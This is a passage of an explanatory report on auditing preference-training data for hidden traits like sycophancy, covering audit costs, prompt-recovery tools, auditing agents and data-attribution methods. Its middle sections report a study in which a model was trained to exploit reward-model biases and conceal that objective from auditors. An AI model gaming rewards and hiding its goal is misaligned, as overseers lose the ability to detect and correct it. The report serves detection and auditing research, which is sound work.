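The computing cost is low. DPO needs about eight arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one pass over 31 million tokens takes about $2.5\times10^{17}$ operations for a model with 1 billion parameters. A processor rented at $3 an hour that completes 200 trillion operations a second would finish in 21 minutes and cost about a dollar. Ten runs of each of the three trained versions would cost about $30, or $250 for a model with 8 billion parameters. Making the substitute pairs would cost more, about $820 at one cent a pair.

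### Why a small model can mislead

With costs this low, an auditor's main reason for using a small model is that the lab won't hand over the weights of the large one. A small model from the same family will show many of a dataset's obvious effects, but it is poorly suited to detecting subliminal ones. Models of different sizes can't share starting weights, and Tang and colleagues saw far weaker transfer between sizes than within one model. When students learned from a teacher's probabilities, the smallest model passed its preference to larger ones but acquired little from them.

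The released model will also go through other training, which might weaken the trait. In Olmo 3, however, the sycophancy persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. Blank and colleagues trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown.

A positive result on a small model is a good reason to test the large one, but a negative result proves little by itself. To make a negative result more informative, the auditor can plant a trait in a copy of the dataset, for example by adding pairs selected for sycophancy, and run the same test. If the test misses the planted trait, it could have missed a real one. Ideally, the lab would run the test on its actual starting checkpoint, and the auditor would choose the questions.

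Hu and colleagues offer a method that doesn't depend on the student learning the trait. Their tool, SALVE, keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a "soft prompt", a block of numbers that stands in for the system prompt, to make the dataset as predictable as possible. SALVE then has the model write out its system prompt in words and searches sentence by sentence for the wording that best fits the data. On number lists from teacher models that favored a particular animal, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right one. When a language model was instead given examples and proposed prompts over many rounds, none of 20 did. SALVE also worked on data that had little effect on the students.

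The method also worked on preference pairs. For almost every student model, at least one of three attempts on the selected pairs produced a prompt that revealed the trait, while randomly chosen pairs almost always produced generic prompts. Readers still have reason to be sceptical of the output, because one prompt recovered from the sycophancy data included a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs". Hu and colleagues tested only datasets with planted traits, and a single prompt may capture only the strongest effect in a mixed dataset.

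### Auditing a model for an unknown objective

A fixed set of questions can find only the traits that its writers thought of. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a trait without being told what to look for. They trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models to get high scores, and to conceal this objective. Four teams had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed.

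The successful teams had both weights and data, so their success doesn't show how much the data helped. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds some evidence from AI agents that attempted the same audit. A single agent succeeded 13 per cent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Tools for searching the training data by meaning and for examining the model's internal activity were key to success. Anthropic also used this audit to develop the agents, so the success rates may be too optimistic.

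Searching by meaning worked because the training data included documents that described the biases in plain language. It would not help with lists of numbers or with the Olmo 3 pairs.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) supports this distinction. It tested an AI agent on 56 models with hidden behaviours. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Most of that gain came from models trained on documents describing the behaviour, where success reached 86.6 per cent. The tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations. Preference pairs are examples too, so an auditor testing them should expect a success rate well below 86.6 per cent. But the auditor also has a second model that differs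 only in the dataset under test, which the *AuditBench* agent lacked. An agent could question both models and look for differences.

### Tracing a behaviour back to particular pairs

If a test reveals an unwanted behaviour, the lab will want to know which pairs caused it. The direct method is to remove one pair, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for each of the 82,000 pairs in the running example would cost about $680,000 for a model with 8 billion parameters, and the effect of a single pair would be too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains the usual alternative, an influence function, which estimates how a model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model.

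TracIn, a simpler relative that *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes, uses checkpoints saved during training. For a training example $z$ and a test example $z'$, it adds up

$$\sum_{\tau} \eta_\tau\,\nabla L(\theta_\tau,z)\cdot\nabla L(\theta_\tau,z')$$

where $\theta_\tau$ stands for the weights at checkpoint $\tau$, $\eta_\tau$ is the learning rate and $\nabla L$ is the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest. A large positive sum means that learning from $z$ also made $z'$ more likely. For preference pairs, $L$ is the DPO loss. At the start of training, reversing a pair's verdict exactly reverses its influence, so the method responds to the verdict as well as the text.

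Evidence on how well such methods work is mixed, and little of it concerns values. *Influcoder* (2026) reports that influence methods consistently beat simpler ones at finding toxic examples and the sources of facts, but that a method based on a model's internal activity was better at selecting training data on a large scale. In *DataDignity* (2026), Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles, asked them questions and tried to find the article behind each answer. The best ordinary text search included a correct source in its top ten results 37.3 per cent of the time, while their own method, which learned from known matches, did so 52.2 per cent of the time. Each of those facts had an identifiable source, whereas a value may come from thousands of training pairs.

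The most relevant figures for preference data come from probe-based attribution, which Xiao and Aranguri introduced in 2026. The method compares a model's internal activity before and after preference training to find a direction for the behaviour, then ranks pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected responses matches that direction. According to Blank and colleagues, removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced one unwanted behaviour, in which extra instructions led a model to comply with requests, by 63 per cent. Gradient-based methods and an AI judge achieved smaller reductions.

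The same method failed on sycophancy in Olmo 3. Blank and colleagues removed as many as 60,000 pairs, and the sycophancy rate barely changed. They found that about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly through the dataset.

To find out which situation it faces, a lab can remove the 5,000 pairs that an attribution method ranks highest, retrain, and compare the result with a model trained without 5,000 random pairs. If only the first removal reduces the behaviour, the highest-ranked pairs are at least part of the cause. If neither does, deleting more pairs is unlikely to help, and the lab should change how it makes the pairs. Blank and colleagues suggest taking the winning and losing answers from models that are about equally sycophantic. A lab can do this only if it has measured how sycophantic each model is and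 recorded which model wrote each answer.
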